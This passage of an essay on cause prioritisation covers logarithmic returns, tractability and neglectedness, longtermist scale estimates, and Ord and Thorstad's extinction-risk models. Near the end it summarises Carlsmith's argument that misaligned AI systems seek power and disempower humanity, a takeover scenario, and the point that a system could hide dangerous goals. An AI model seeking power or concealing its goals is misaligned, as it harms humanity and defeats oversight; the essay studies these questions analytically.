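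Logarithmic returns alone do not make problems equally tractable, because they don't determine how much each doubling achieves. For example, under the Pareto distribution, another model that Cotton-Barratt considers, each doubling has the same chance of success however many have failed, but that chance depends on a parameter, α, that we have to estimate separately. An α of 0.15 gives 10% per doubling and an α of 0.015 gives 1%, and he sees no obvious way to choose between such values by reasoning alone. When a reader asked Kwa whether he was assuming his conclusion, Kwa replied that he had assumed only that a problem's tractability changes little as the problem becomes less neglected, and that a narrow range across problems followed from this. But the narrow range follows only with a further assumption about how hard the problems could be, such as a limit on k.

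### From single problems to whole fields

Most causes contain many problems, some much easier than others. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argues that such causes also tend to gain about the same amount from each doubling of resources. His companion essay on the theory assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems are not systematically more valuable. If researchers start with the easiest problems, each order of magnitude of difficulty contains about as many problems as the one before and yields about the same total benefit, but takes ten times the resources.

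The result does not depend much on researchers knowing which problems are easiest. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, in which researchers divided their effort equally among all the unsolved ones. After 1,000 units of effort, the return on the next unit was about a quarter of what it was after 200 units, whereas logarithmic returns would have made it a fifth. The logarithmic approximation got worse as the field ran out of unsolved problems.

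Some historical evidence supports logarithmic returns. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries had come at a steady pace while the resources devoted to science grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. Cotton-Barratt adds that approvals of new drugs in the United States have also stayed roughly steady while resources grew exponentially, though he notes that this may have other causes. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields but closer to a square root in young ones, where the number of first-rate contributors therefore grew faster than a logarithmic law predicts. This evidence concerns returns within a field and doesn't compare what different fields gain from a doubling of resources,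 so it cannot confirm that tractability varies little between them.

Such a comparison would also depend on how we define each problem. In an example from Cotton-Barratt, spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months per decade. Spending then doubles about every 23 years, so each doubling brings about 14 more months of healthy life. A doubling solves 12% of the problem if we define it as a lack of ten more years of healthy life, but only 1.2% if we define it as a lack of a hundred. The benefit per dollar is the same in both cases, because the larger problem has ten times the scale.

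A reader of Kwa's post suspected that people define problems so that they are mostly unsolved but not hopeless. Fewer than 10% of people are undernourished, yet it seems unnatural to call undernourishment more than 90% solved. If the reader is right, tractability varies little partly because of how people define problems. This is harmless when we multiply all three factors, but it makes tractability scores hard to interpret by themselves.

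### When we know more than the model assumes

In the discussion below Kwa's post, Cotton-Barratt supported the argument but described logarithmic returns as "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning a starting assumption for people who know little about a problem. He gave the example of a COVID vaccine early in the pandemic, when nobody had yet spent anything on one. Going from $1 million to $2 million would obviously have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. Small early efforts can sometimes attract larger ones, which may bring expected returns closer to logarithmic, but in this case much more money was certain to come anyway.

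For problems with a known price, the model can be wrong by any amount. Kwa's own example is a pile of rubbish in a backyard, which people can clear at a roughly constant cost per truckload. Suppose the whole job costs $1 million. If the owner has spent $100, doubling that clears another 0.01% of the pile, but if the owner has spent $100,000, doubling that clears another 10%. Tractability has risen a thousandfold and neglectedness has fallen a thousandfold, so the two changes cancel and a dollar removes as much rubbish as before. Global health's scores in the five-problem table largely cancel in the same way.

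Kwa also makes an exception for problems that nobody knows how to attack. He quotes Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, who said that he and his colleagues never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to approach them. Each would be enormously valuable and almost nobody works on them, so only low tractability can explain why they are absent from lists of promising causes. Kwa therefore limits his claim to problems that people spend time analysing, for which he thinks tractability spans two or three orders of magnitude. But people have usually judged a problem to be at least somewhat tractable before they analyse it, so tractability can strongly affect which problems enter a ranking even if it has little effect on their order.

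Another commenter argued that past failure is evidence that a problem is hard. Kwa had described a high school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem of unknown difficulty, and had estimated that the student probably has more than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100 hours. The commenter thought an estimate below 1% could be reasonable if the student had tried every available technique and could not learn new ones. Kwa came to agree that the chance could easily be below 1% for some kinds of problem. He still thought a real research field was more like a student who can keep learning, because an academic community is less likely to run out of ideas.

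The log-uniform model oddly implies that failure makes the next doubling of spending more likely to succeed. If a field with k = 3 spends ten times as much without success, the easiest third of the range is ruled out, k falls to 2, and the next doubling's chance of success rises from 10% to 15%. A better treatment also allows for doubt about how hard the problem is in general. Suppose each doubling has either a 10% or a 0.1% chance of success, and we think the two are equally likely. The average is about 5%. After ten failed doublings, it would fall to 2.7%. It would take 30 failed doublings, a billionfold increase in spending, to bring it down to 0.5%. Failure alone is therefore fairly weak evidence that a problem in a young field is intractable, though the reasons for the failure may be much more informative.

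A further objection is that when a field has almost no funding, its very high neglectedness score may partly reflect low tractability. One commenter investigated adaptation to extreme heat for a prize competition and ruled it out as an area for giving because there seemed to be no organisations to fund. Regulations may also prevent foreign donors from funding an excellent programme. The commenter accepted that donors could pay to found new organisations, but doubted that the returns would be logarithmic. Wagner-Döbler's results suggest unusually good returns in young fields, but he studied fields that already had researchers. The rubric's assumed minimum of $1 million a year at least stops neglectedness scores from rising without limit.

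### What the data on interventions can tell us

There are better measurements of how much individual programmes differ. In 2013 Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who advises 80,000 Hours, analysed about 100 health interventions in developing countries, using estimates of how much illness each prevented per dollar. The best were around 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst and around 50 times as cost-effective as the median. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours later looked for similar data in other fields. The table shows some of the comparisons from 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023). It gives the average result of the best 2.5% of interventions as a multiple of the median and of the mean.

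| Field | Interventions | Best 2.5% ÷ median | Best 2.5% ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health in developing countries | 107 | 52 | 11 |
| Public health in the UK | about 200 | 120 | 15 |
| US social policy, beneficial programmes only | about 300 | 68 | 16 |
| Education in poorer countries | 41 | 220 | 20 |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | about 20 | 18 | 8 |

These figures probably exaggerate the real differences, because the programme with the best estimate is often one whose errors happened to be favourable. In the data Ord used, insecticide-treated bednets were estimated to prevent 90 DALYs per $1,000. By 2022, the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation was equivalent to about 6 DALYs per $1,000. Todd attributes most of this drop to inaccuracy in the original figures, and some to donors having used up the best opportunities. After such corrections,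 he guesses that the best 2.5% of measurable interventions in a cause are 3–10 times better than the mean. Including work that nobody can measure in advance, such as research and lobbying, might widen the spread by another factor of 2–10.

Large differences between programmes within a cause don't prove that tractability varies enormously between causes. Suppose two causes each have ten equally expensive programmes, one of which achieves 100 units of good per dollar while the other nine achieve 1 each. The best programme in each cause is 100 times as cost-effective as the rest, but the two causes have the same average and their best programmes are equally good. A donor would have a strong reason to choose carefully among programmes but no reason to prefer either cause.

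Cost-effectiveness is also the product of all three factors, so a difference in it may have little to do with tractability. In data that 80,000 Hours collected, an average public health intervention in the UK gains 1 QALY per £1,000, while an average health intervention in developing countries prevents 23 DALYs per $1,000. Todd notes that this difference roughly matches the difference in incomes, as we would expect if returns to health spending were logarithmic. Richer people already spend much more on their health, so an extra dollar is a smaller proportional increase. If this explains the difference, health is more neglected in developing countries but may be about equally tractable in both places. That is consistent with Kwa's view, but the comparison is only between two kinds of health care, and we can learn little about research or advocacy from programmes with measured results.

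Differences within a cause can still distort a ranking when a scorer treats causes inconsistently. If the scorer assumes that extra money for one cause will go to its best programmes and extra money for another will go to average ones, the first will look about ten times as tractable for no good reason, going by the table's last column, a difference of two points on the rubric.

### When extra work does harm

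About 70 of the roughly 370 US social policies in the collection (19%) had negative estimated benefits. Harmful results were rare in the health data, although 80,000 Hours suspects this is partly because researchers tend to study programmes that already look promising. Kwa's argument does not cover harm, because his lower limit applies to work that may fail to solve a problem, and the worst result in his model is that a doubling achieves nothing.

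A logarithmic score cannot represent harm either, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. Suppose that doubling the work on a problem would either reduce it by 10% or make it 10% worse. If the chance of improvement is 55%, the expected reduction is 1%, which scores 4 points for solvability. If the chance is 51%, the expected reduction is 0.2%, which scores 2.6. At 50% the expected reduction is zero, and below 50% extra funding is harmful on average, so in both cases there is no score. A small drop in confidence can therefore take a cause from an ordinary score to none, and when funding is harmful on average, the expected harm increases with the cause's scale.

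Some causes may be close to this point. One of Kwa's commenters gave the example of wild animal welfare, which we understand so poorly that we often can't tell whether an intervention would help or hurt the animals. The same commenter cited the grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser's remark that almost all the AI governance interventions he looks into are as likely to be net negative as net positive. When harm is a realistic possibility, it is better to estimate benefits and harms in ordinary units and subtract the harms from the benefits before taking logarithms. If the result is negative, the cause should not be funded, whatever its scale.

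### Neglectedness has a much wider range

Even if Kwa is right that tractability varies by a factor of no more than 100, cause rankings still depend on neglectedness as well as scale. Annual spending on different causes covers most of the rubric's range of $100,000 to $100 billion. Work on the moral status of digital minds gets the equivalent of only a few million dollars a year, about 100,000 times less than global health.

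How widely each factor varies also depends on whether we count only direct effort, as 80,000 Hours usually does, or indirect effort too. Suppose that direct spending on a problem is $10 million a year, and that $10 billion a year of other research contributes just as much per dollar. Doubling the direct spending increases the total by only 0.1%. If doubling everything would solve 10% of the problem, doubling the direct spending would solve about 0.014%. The problem scores 0.3 for solvability and 8 for neglectedness if we count only direct spending, but 6 and 2 if we count everything. The two totals are almost equal, though the share of the problem solved by a doubling differs by a factor of about 700. Kwa's hundredfold range is plausible only if we count all the useful effort.

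Donors can also have good reasons for spending little on a problem. 80,000 Hours warns that neglectedness is a useful guide only when others are ignoring a problem for bad reasons. It expects bad reasons to be common because many people place little value on, for instance, the interests of future generations. But if donors have stayed away because the work looks hopeless, a problem that scores high on neglectedness should score low on tractability.

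With these qualifications, we can repeat the rough calculation of each factor's share of the spread, this time assuming that tractability is exactly the same for every problem. Scale varies over eight orders of magnitude and neglectedness, in practice, over five. If scale and neglectedness were independent and evenly spread, scale would account for 8² ÷ (8² + 5²), or 72%, of the variance in the totals. Its share would reach 90% only if neglectedness varied by a factor of less than about 500, but spending on global health and spending against factory farming already differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

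## Separating values from facts in a scale estimate

Where scale does decide a ranking, critics still need to show that estimates of scale mostly express the ranker's values. We can check this by breaking such an estimate into its inputs. For an existential risk, it has roughly this form:

scale = probability of the catastrophe × lives lost if it happens × moral weight of each life

The lives lost include those that would never begin. An input to the estimate is a value if two people who agreed about everything that will ever happen could still disagree about it. Otherwise it is a fact, even if nobody can check it yet.

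| Input | Kind | What people disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Value | How much future people, animals and digital minds matter |
| Time discounting | Value | Whether a benefit matters less because it comes later |
| Population ethics | Value | Whether adding happy people makes the world better |
| Duration | Fact | How long humanity would last without the catastrophe |
| Population | Fact | How many people would be alive at any time |
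| Probability | Fact | How likely the catastrophe is |
| Later risks | Fact | Whether something else would soon destroy humanity anyway |
| Persistence | Fact | Whether the effects of an action last or fade |

### The value inputs

Longtermists often separate facts from values themselves. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, starts from the observation that an astronomical number of people could exist in the future, then adds the moral claim that the importance of an event does not depend on when it happens.

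Some inputs to a scale estimate combine facts and values. 80,000 Hours estimates that people kill between 255 billion and 605 billion farmed crabs, crayfish, lobsters and shrimp for food each year. If one of these animals counts for a thousandth of a person, the yearly toll is equivalent to at least 255 million people, and if it counts for a millionth, to at least 255,000. The choice of weight matters far more than the uncertainty in the count. That weight is partly a factual matter, because it depends in part on how intensely the animals suffer. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found it difficult to justify extremely low estimates of farmed animals' capacity to suffer. Estimates involving digital minds also combine the factual question of whether a computer program could be conscious with the moral question of whether a conscious program would matter as much as a person.

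A discount rate can also combine a value judgment with a factual estimate. Under pure time preference, a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, a benefit 500 years away has less than a hundredth of the weight of the same benefit today, and an endless future of constant yearly value is worth only as much as 100 undiscounted years. Many philosophers find this view hard to justify. But we can also discount a future benefit because it may never arrive. A constant 1% yearly chance of extinction has the same effect on the sum as a 1% rate of pure time preference, so the discount rate alone doesn't show whether its user cares little about future people or doubts that they will exist.

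Population ethics compares worlds with different numbers of people. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, so a large and happy future is worth a great deal. Critical-level utilitarianism first subtracts a fixed amount, c, from each person's welfare, so an extra person improves the world only if their welfare is above c. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by average welfare alone. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine ten billion people who each have a welfare of 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or create n new people with a welfare of 1.5. On the total view, creating people is better once n exceeds about 6.7 billion, but on the average view, raising the existing people is better however large n is.

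The average view may still make the size of the future important, however, because the average includes everyone the choice does not affect, such as past people and animals. If this background population has Z members with an average welfare of z, adding n people with a welfare of w raises the average by n(w − z) ÷ (Z + n). While n is much smaller than Z, the gain is nearly proportional to n, as on a critical-level view with c equal to z. When n is much larger than Z, the gain levels off near w − z. Suppose there are also 10¹⁵ animals with an average welfare of 0.5. Creating a trillion people then raises the average about 100 times as much as doubling the welfare of the ten billion does. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is far larger than present humanity, since the Earth holds trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals at any time.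 How much an average utilitarian should worry about extinction therefore depends partly on how many animals there are.

### From eight billion lives to 10⁴⁵

For someone who counts only people alive today, about eight billion lives are at stake. Counting future people raises the number by an amount that depends on predictions. In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he took to contain about 10¹³ stars. With ten billion people around each star, it would hold 10²³ people at a time. For digital minds, he assumed that the computers around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that simulating one human mind takes 10¹⁷, which allows about 10³⁸ human lives per century across the supercluster. In 2013 he estimated that the whole future could contain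 at least 10³² century-long biological lives, or 10⁵² simulated ones.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, begin with more modest possibilities, which they take from a report by Newberry.

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth only, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
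| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Two people who count every human life equally could disagree about which of the three scenarios without digital life is most likely. Their estimates of scale might then differ by 22 orders of magnitude, or 44 points on a rubric with a maximum of 16 for scale. They would disagree only about facts, such as whether people will settle other planets and how long they will survive there.

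In an expected value, even a small chance of the largest future can outweigh everything else. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill think that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, but they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ so that their argument doesn't have to depend on tiny chances of speculative futures. Even the lowest figure can be interpreted in more than one way. Ten billion people per century for a million years gives 10¹⁴ lives. Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper points out that a 0.1% chance of a population that size surviving for a billion years gives the same expected number. Newberry's abstract, in What We Owe the Future's *Supplementary Materials*, describes 100 trillion lives as a conservative estimate for an Earth-bound future, and estimating the true size of the future as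 more speculative.

Counting 10¹⁴ future people instead of eight billion present ones multiplies the lives at stake by 12,500. Uncertainty about a single probability can have as large an effect. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate the risk of an extinction-level pandemic in the next 100 years, and their results ranged from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, a factor of 12,000. Either factor changes a score on the rubric by about 8 points. Greaves and MacAskill, who cite this work, consider the method behind the highest estimate flawed and average the other two to get about 1 in 22,000. Those two estimates still differ by a factor of several hundred.

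Facts also affect the ranking of causes that appeal to the same values. Using their most cautious estimate of the future, 10¹⁴ lives, Greaves and MacAskill calculate that $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives. The same money saves the equivalent of 0.02 lives through pandemic preparedness and 0.00003 through asteroid detection. Malaria bednets save 0.025 lives for $100, so only AI safety beats them. These results combine scale with tractability and cost, and the AI result depends on guesses that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1% and that $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes.

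How much worse extinction would be than a lesser disaster also depends partly on facts. The argument that extinction is far worse than a war that kills 99% of people assumes that civilisation recovers from the war. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden) gives a reason to doubt that the population would return to its old path. In standard economic models of fertility, the number of children people have depends on economic conditions. A disaster that destroyed people and capital in equal proportion would leave those conditions unchanged, so the population would stay proportionally smaller permanently. Taken literally, these models imply that a war that destroyed 99% of both would cause 99% of the loss from extinction, even for someone who counts all future people. Such a war is far outside the conditions the models normally describe, but the example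 shows that recovery is an assumption.

### If the risk never falls

The longtermist argument depends on effects that last, so Greaves and MacAskill look for persistent states, conditions in which the world would remain for an extremely long time once it had entered them. Extinction is one. They argue that humanity's continued existence is another, but that is true only if later risks are low. Two more are a world controlled by a superintelligent AI system and a dictatorship that uses such a system to preserve its ideology indefinitely.

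A simple model by Toby Ord shows how much depends on this condition. Suppose that every century carries the same risk r of extinction and that each century humanity survives is worth v. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, but almost a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

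Now suppose that we can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing any later risk. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus V for the later ones, and v + V simplifies to v ÷ r. The value of the cut is then

(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The risk r cancels, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century. A higher risk makes the cut larger in percentage points but shortens the future that the cut protects.

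The philosopher David Thorstad uses this result in *High risk, low reward* to dispute that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Many people who make this claim also believe that the risk is high. Ord, for instance, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In the constant-risk model, this pessimism does not help their case, and it weakens the case if we measure risk reduction in percentage points. A cut of a given size is then worth 100 times less when the risk is 20% per century than when it is 0.2%. Thorstad's argument is compatible with total utilitarianism and with counting future people fully, so his main objection concerns facts rather than longtermists' values.

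He also tests more optimistic assumptions, in which value grows over time. If the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v ÷ r. If the nth century is worth n²v, the cut is worth f × v × (2 − r) ÷ r². With a risk of 20%, a cut of one tenth is then worth 0.5v in the first case and 4.5v in the second. With a risk of 0.02%, the same cut is worth 500v or about five million v. Growth can therefore make risk reduction enormously valuable, but mainly for people who think that the risk is already low. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century also adds little when the risk is high. With constant value and a risk of 20%, it is worth only five ninths of v.

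### A time of perils

Pessimists have a better reply. They can argue that risk is high now but will fall sharply if humanity gets through the next few centuries, a view that Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose that the risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops to q. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q) ÷ q

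The first term is the gain during the dangerous period and is at most f × v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when r is 20%.

| Risk per century after the perils | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
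| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The highest and lowest values differ by a factor of 1,600, although the value of a century of human life is the same in every cell. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The person at risk for a weekend should invest heavily in surviving it, while the person at risk for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time that remains.

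Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall soon enough or far enough. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hope humanity will become wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But if a country with 5% of the world's people joined a single world government, the population whose safety it considered would grow only twentyfold, and pessimists need the risk to fall by much more than that. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that the model assumes societies allocate their resources optimally and treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists worry about new technologies. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000. Thorstad thinks a hostile superintelligence or an engineered pandemic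 could probably reach Mars too.

Thorstad's criticism is less conclusive for AI than for other existential risks, because he leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils. It might do so, for example, by placing civilisation under a single authority able to manage the remaining dangers. Making AI safe could then lower the risk in later centuries as well as in this one. Thorstad says that answering this argument would require more discussion of AI than his paper has room for.

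The time of perils can also matter to people who think it unlikely. A constant risk of 20% per century gives humanity about a 1 in 5 billion chance of surviving for 10,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Suppose someone is 99% confident in the constant risk but allows a 1% chance that the risk will stay at 20% for two centuries and then fall to 0.01% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 160, or about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as in the constant-risk model.

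The same reply argues that even a constant risk could be much lower than critics assume. The economist Nicholas Stern used an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, considers at least ten times too high. At 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, and at 0.01%, about 10,000. Someone who finds both figures equally credible should expect about 5,500 years, equivalent to a constant risk of 0.018%, which is much closer to 0.01% than to 0.1%.

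A single estimate of scale does not show any of these choices. According to a forum *Summary* of another of his papers, on mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk, Thorstad argues that leading models omit important parameters and so inflate by many orders of magnitude the value of reducing risk. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the Ord model to allow for varying risks, effects that last for different lengths of time and more patterns of growth, which makes it possible to test how sensitive a result is to each assumption.

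### The 80,000 Hours exchange rate

The 80,000 Hours rubric treats cutting extinction risk by one percentage point as equal to saving one billion QALYs a year. The organisation takes a longtermist perspective, so we might expect this exchange rate to reflect enormous future populations.

The people alive today provide a useful baseline. If these roughly eight billion people have 40 years left on average, they have about 320 billion life-years between them. A one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction saves 1% of these, or 3.2 billion life-years. That is a one-time gain, whereas the rubric equates the cut with one billion QALYs every year.

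To compare a one-off gain with a yearly one, we need to know how long the extra work goes on, which the rubric doesn't specify. If one year of extra work achieves the whole cut in risk, we should compare it with one year of health work, which saves one billion QALYs. The rubric would then give extinction risk less than a third of the weight that present people's remaining years alone would justify. But if the extra work has to continue for a century, health work would save 100 billion QALYs in the same time, and the rubric would give extinction risk 31 times the weight that those remaining years would justify.

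The table compares both readings with other ways of valuing the cut, assuming 800 billion QALYs per century of human life (eight billion people for 100 years) and 80 QALYs per future life.

| Basis | Value of a one-point cut, in QALYs |
|---|---|
| Rubric, one year of work | 1 billion |
| Present people only | 3.2 billion |
| All future people, constant risk of 20% per century | 40 billion |
| Rubric, a century of work | 100 billion |
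| 10¹⁴ future lives | 80 trillion |
| 10²⁴ future lives | 8 × 10²³ |

Even if the work takes a century, the exchange rate is only moderately longtermist. It would suit someone who counts future people fully but expects a constant extinction risk of 8% per century. The smallest future population that Greaves and MacAskill consider would justify a rate 800 times as high, which would add about six points to AI's scale score. Someone who counted only present people would subtract three points from the rubric's score if the work took a century, but add one if it took a year.

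80,000 Hours calls the trade-offs between its yardsticks extremely uncertain and says it does not fully explain the reasoning behind them. Critics can reasonably object that an important value judgement therefore lacks a full justification. But they cannot attribute AI's score on this rubric to trillions of future lives, because the exchange rate gives those lives very little weight.

### When shared values cancel

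The exchange rate has no effect on a comparison between two existential risks. Suppose two catastrophes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, and either would destroy a future worth L. Their scales are p₁ × L and p₂ × L, so the ratio between them is p₁ ÷ p₂. L cancels, and with it the number of future people, the weight they deserve, the discount rate and the level of later risk, as they did for AI and nuclear war. This helps explain why 80,000 Hours considers its scores most robust when two problems are measured by the same standard.

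The cancellation requires both catastrophes to destroy the same amount of value, and they may not. In a classic AI takeover, the system settles other stars, perhaps with a huge population of conscious machines. If that future kept 90% of the value of a human one, an AI catastrophe would be a tenth as bad as extinction, and AI would lose two points for scale. If the machines suffered, it could be worse than extinction. Someone who gives little weight to future people would also give relatively more weight to the deaths in a nuclear war that humanity survives. And if safe AI would lower later risks, removing the danger from AI would protect a more valuable future than removing the danger from nuclear weapons.

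### How likely an AI catastrophe is

Because so much else cancels out, comparisons among existential risks depend heavily on probabilities, and the probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to measure. Many estimates come from surveys. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 leading AI researchers, published in 2018, and another of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate in both was 5%. People who attend such a conference probably worry about these risks more than most, but that bias is much less likely among AI researchers in general. Greaves and MacAskill also use 0.1% as a highly conservative lower bound. On the rubric, AI would score 16 points for scale with a probability of 10%, about 15 with 5% and 12 with 0.1%.

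Another approach splits the catastrophe into steps, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did in an influential argument he set out in 2021 and again in 2025. In the first steps of his argument, it becomes possible and affordable by 2070 to build powerful AI systems that pursue their own goals, and there are strong incentives to do so. The next step is that building systems with suitable goals is much harder than building misaligned ones (systems with goals that people did not intend) that still seem attractive to use. In the last steps, some misaligned systems seek power over people, and this grows until humanity as a whole has lost control, which is an existential catastrophe.

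We can estimate the probability that all six claims are true by giving each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplying. Six probabilities of 90% give 53%, six of 70% give 12% and six of 50% give 1.6%. People who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore reach very different estimates, and an estimate of 10% does not require confidence in any extreme claim.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) concentrates on the claims about misalignment and power. Defenders of the argument point out that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is often useful but denies that an AI system would therefore seek total control. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI systems care so little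 about everything else that they would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking show that such systems are likely.

Some of Thorstad's evidence comes from language models. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system that, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad gave the model GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would do this, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal is good evidence that models can understand what people mean by an instruction, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do when acting on its own. Thorstad notes that a system with dangerous goals could have reasons to hide them. His criticism is a reason to lower an estimate that relies mainly on power-seeking,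 but he does not propose a replacement number.

The last step in Carlsmith's argument is also partly a value judgement, even though it affects the probability. As Thorstad observes, someone could accept that AI systems will displace humanity and still deny that this would be a catastrophe, perhaps because those systems might be wiser and more numerous than us.

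## Ranking AI risk again under different values

In the March 2026 version of its problem list, 80,000 Hours wrote that assessments of tractability "and especially the scale of different global problems depend on your values and worldview". We can test how much AI risk's rank depends on them by holding every factual estimate fixed, changing one value, ranking the causes again and recording where the order changes. We then restore the original value before changing another, so that we can tell which one changed the ranking.

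We can compare causes using break-even tractability, the smallest effect per dollar at which one cause does as much good as another. Nobody knows exactly what a dollar of AI safety work achieves, but we can calculate what it would have to achieve under each set of values and judge whether that is believable.

### What a billion dollars would have to achieve

Suppose a donor must choose between spending $1 billion on AI safety and giving it to charities that prevent early deaths. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, grants made in 2022–2024 saved a life for an average of $3,500 through vitamin A supplements, $4,000 through malaria medicine, $4,500 through cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 through mosquito nets. At a round $5,000, and assuming that the price held for such a large gift, $1 billion would save 200,000 lives. The same money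 does as much good in AI safety if

cut in extinction risk = lives the money would save elsewhere ÷ lives that extinction would cost

For someone who counts only the eight billion people now alive, the required cut is 200,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 0.0025 percentage points (1 in 40,000). Using GiveWell's lowest or highest price instead of $5,000 gives 0.0036 or 0.0023 percentage points respectively, so the exact price hardly matters. For someone who also counts 100 trillion future lives, the smallest future that Greaves and MacAskill considered, the required cut is about 2 in a billion.

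Many people hold views somewhere in between.

| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Cut in risk that $1 billion must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 8 billion | 1 in 40,000 |
| Everyone, discounted by 1% a year | 10 billion | 1 in 50,000 |
| The future, at 10 times the weight of the present | 88 billion | 1 in 440,000 |
| The future, at 100 times the weight of the present | 808 billion | 1 in 4 million |
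| 100 trillion future lives, each at 1% of full weight | 1 trillion | 1 in 5 million |
| 100 trillion future lives, at full weight | 100 trillion | 1 in 500 million |

At the second row's rate of pure time preference, an endless future is worth as much as 100 years at today's population, or ten billion lives of 80 years each. The row leaves out the smaller discount on the later years of the people the charities save. Someone with this view gives every future person some weight, but needs almost the same evidence about AI safety as someone who gives them none.

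Greaves and MacAskill cautiously guessed that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% and that $1 billion would reduce that chance by 1%, so the money would cut the risk by 1 in 100,000. On those guesses, the donor should choose the health charities in the first two rows and AI safety in the other four. The order flips at 20 billion lives, when all future people together count for one and a half times as much as everyone alive today. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the other guess stays the same, $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 1,000, and AI safety ranks higher in every row. So in this comparison, values change the ranking only for someone who thinks the risk is small.

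Under the first row's values, the ranking depends on evidence about tractability. If the risk is 10%, $1 billion has to remove one part in 4,000 of it, which many people would find easy to believe. If the risk is 0.1%, the same money has to remove one part in 40, and a sceptic could reasonably ask how anyone knows that it would. A donor who uses the last row's values needs to remove only one part in 50 million of a 10% risk, so almost any positive effect is enough. No study could distinguish an effect that small from zero. The donor still needs good reason to think that the work helps more than it harms, because on these values a project that raises the risk by 2 in a billion does as much harm as the health charities do good.

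### Years of life and the date of the catastrophe

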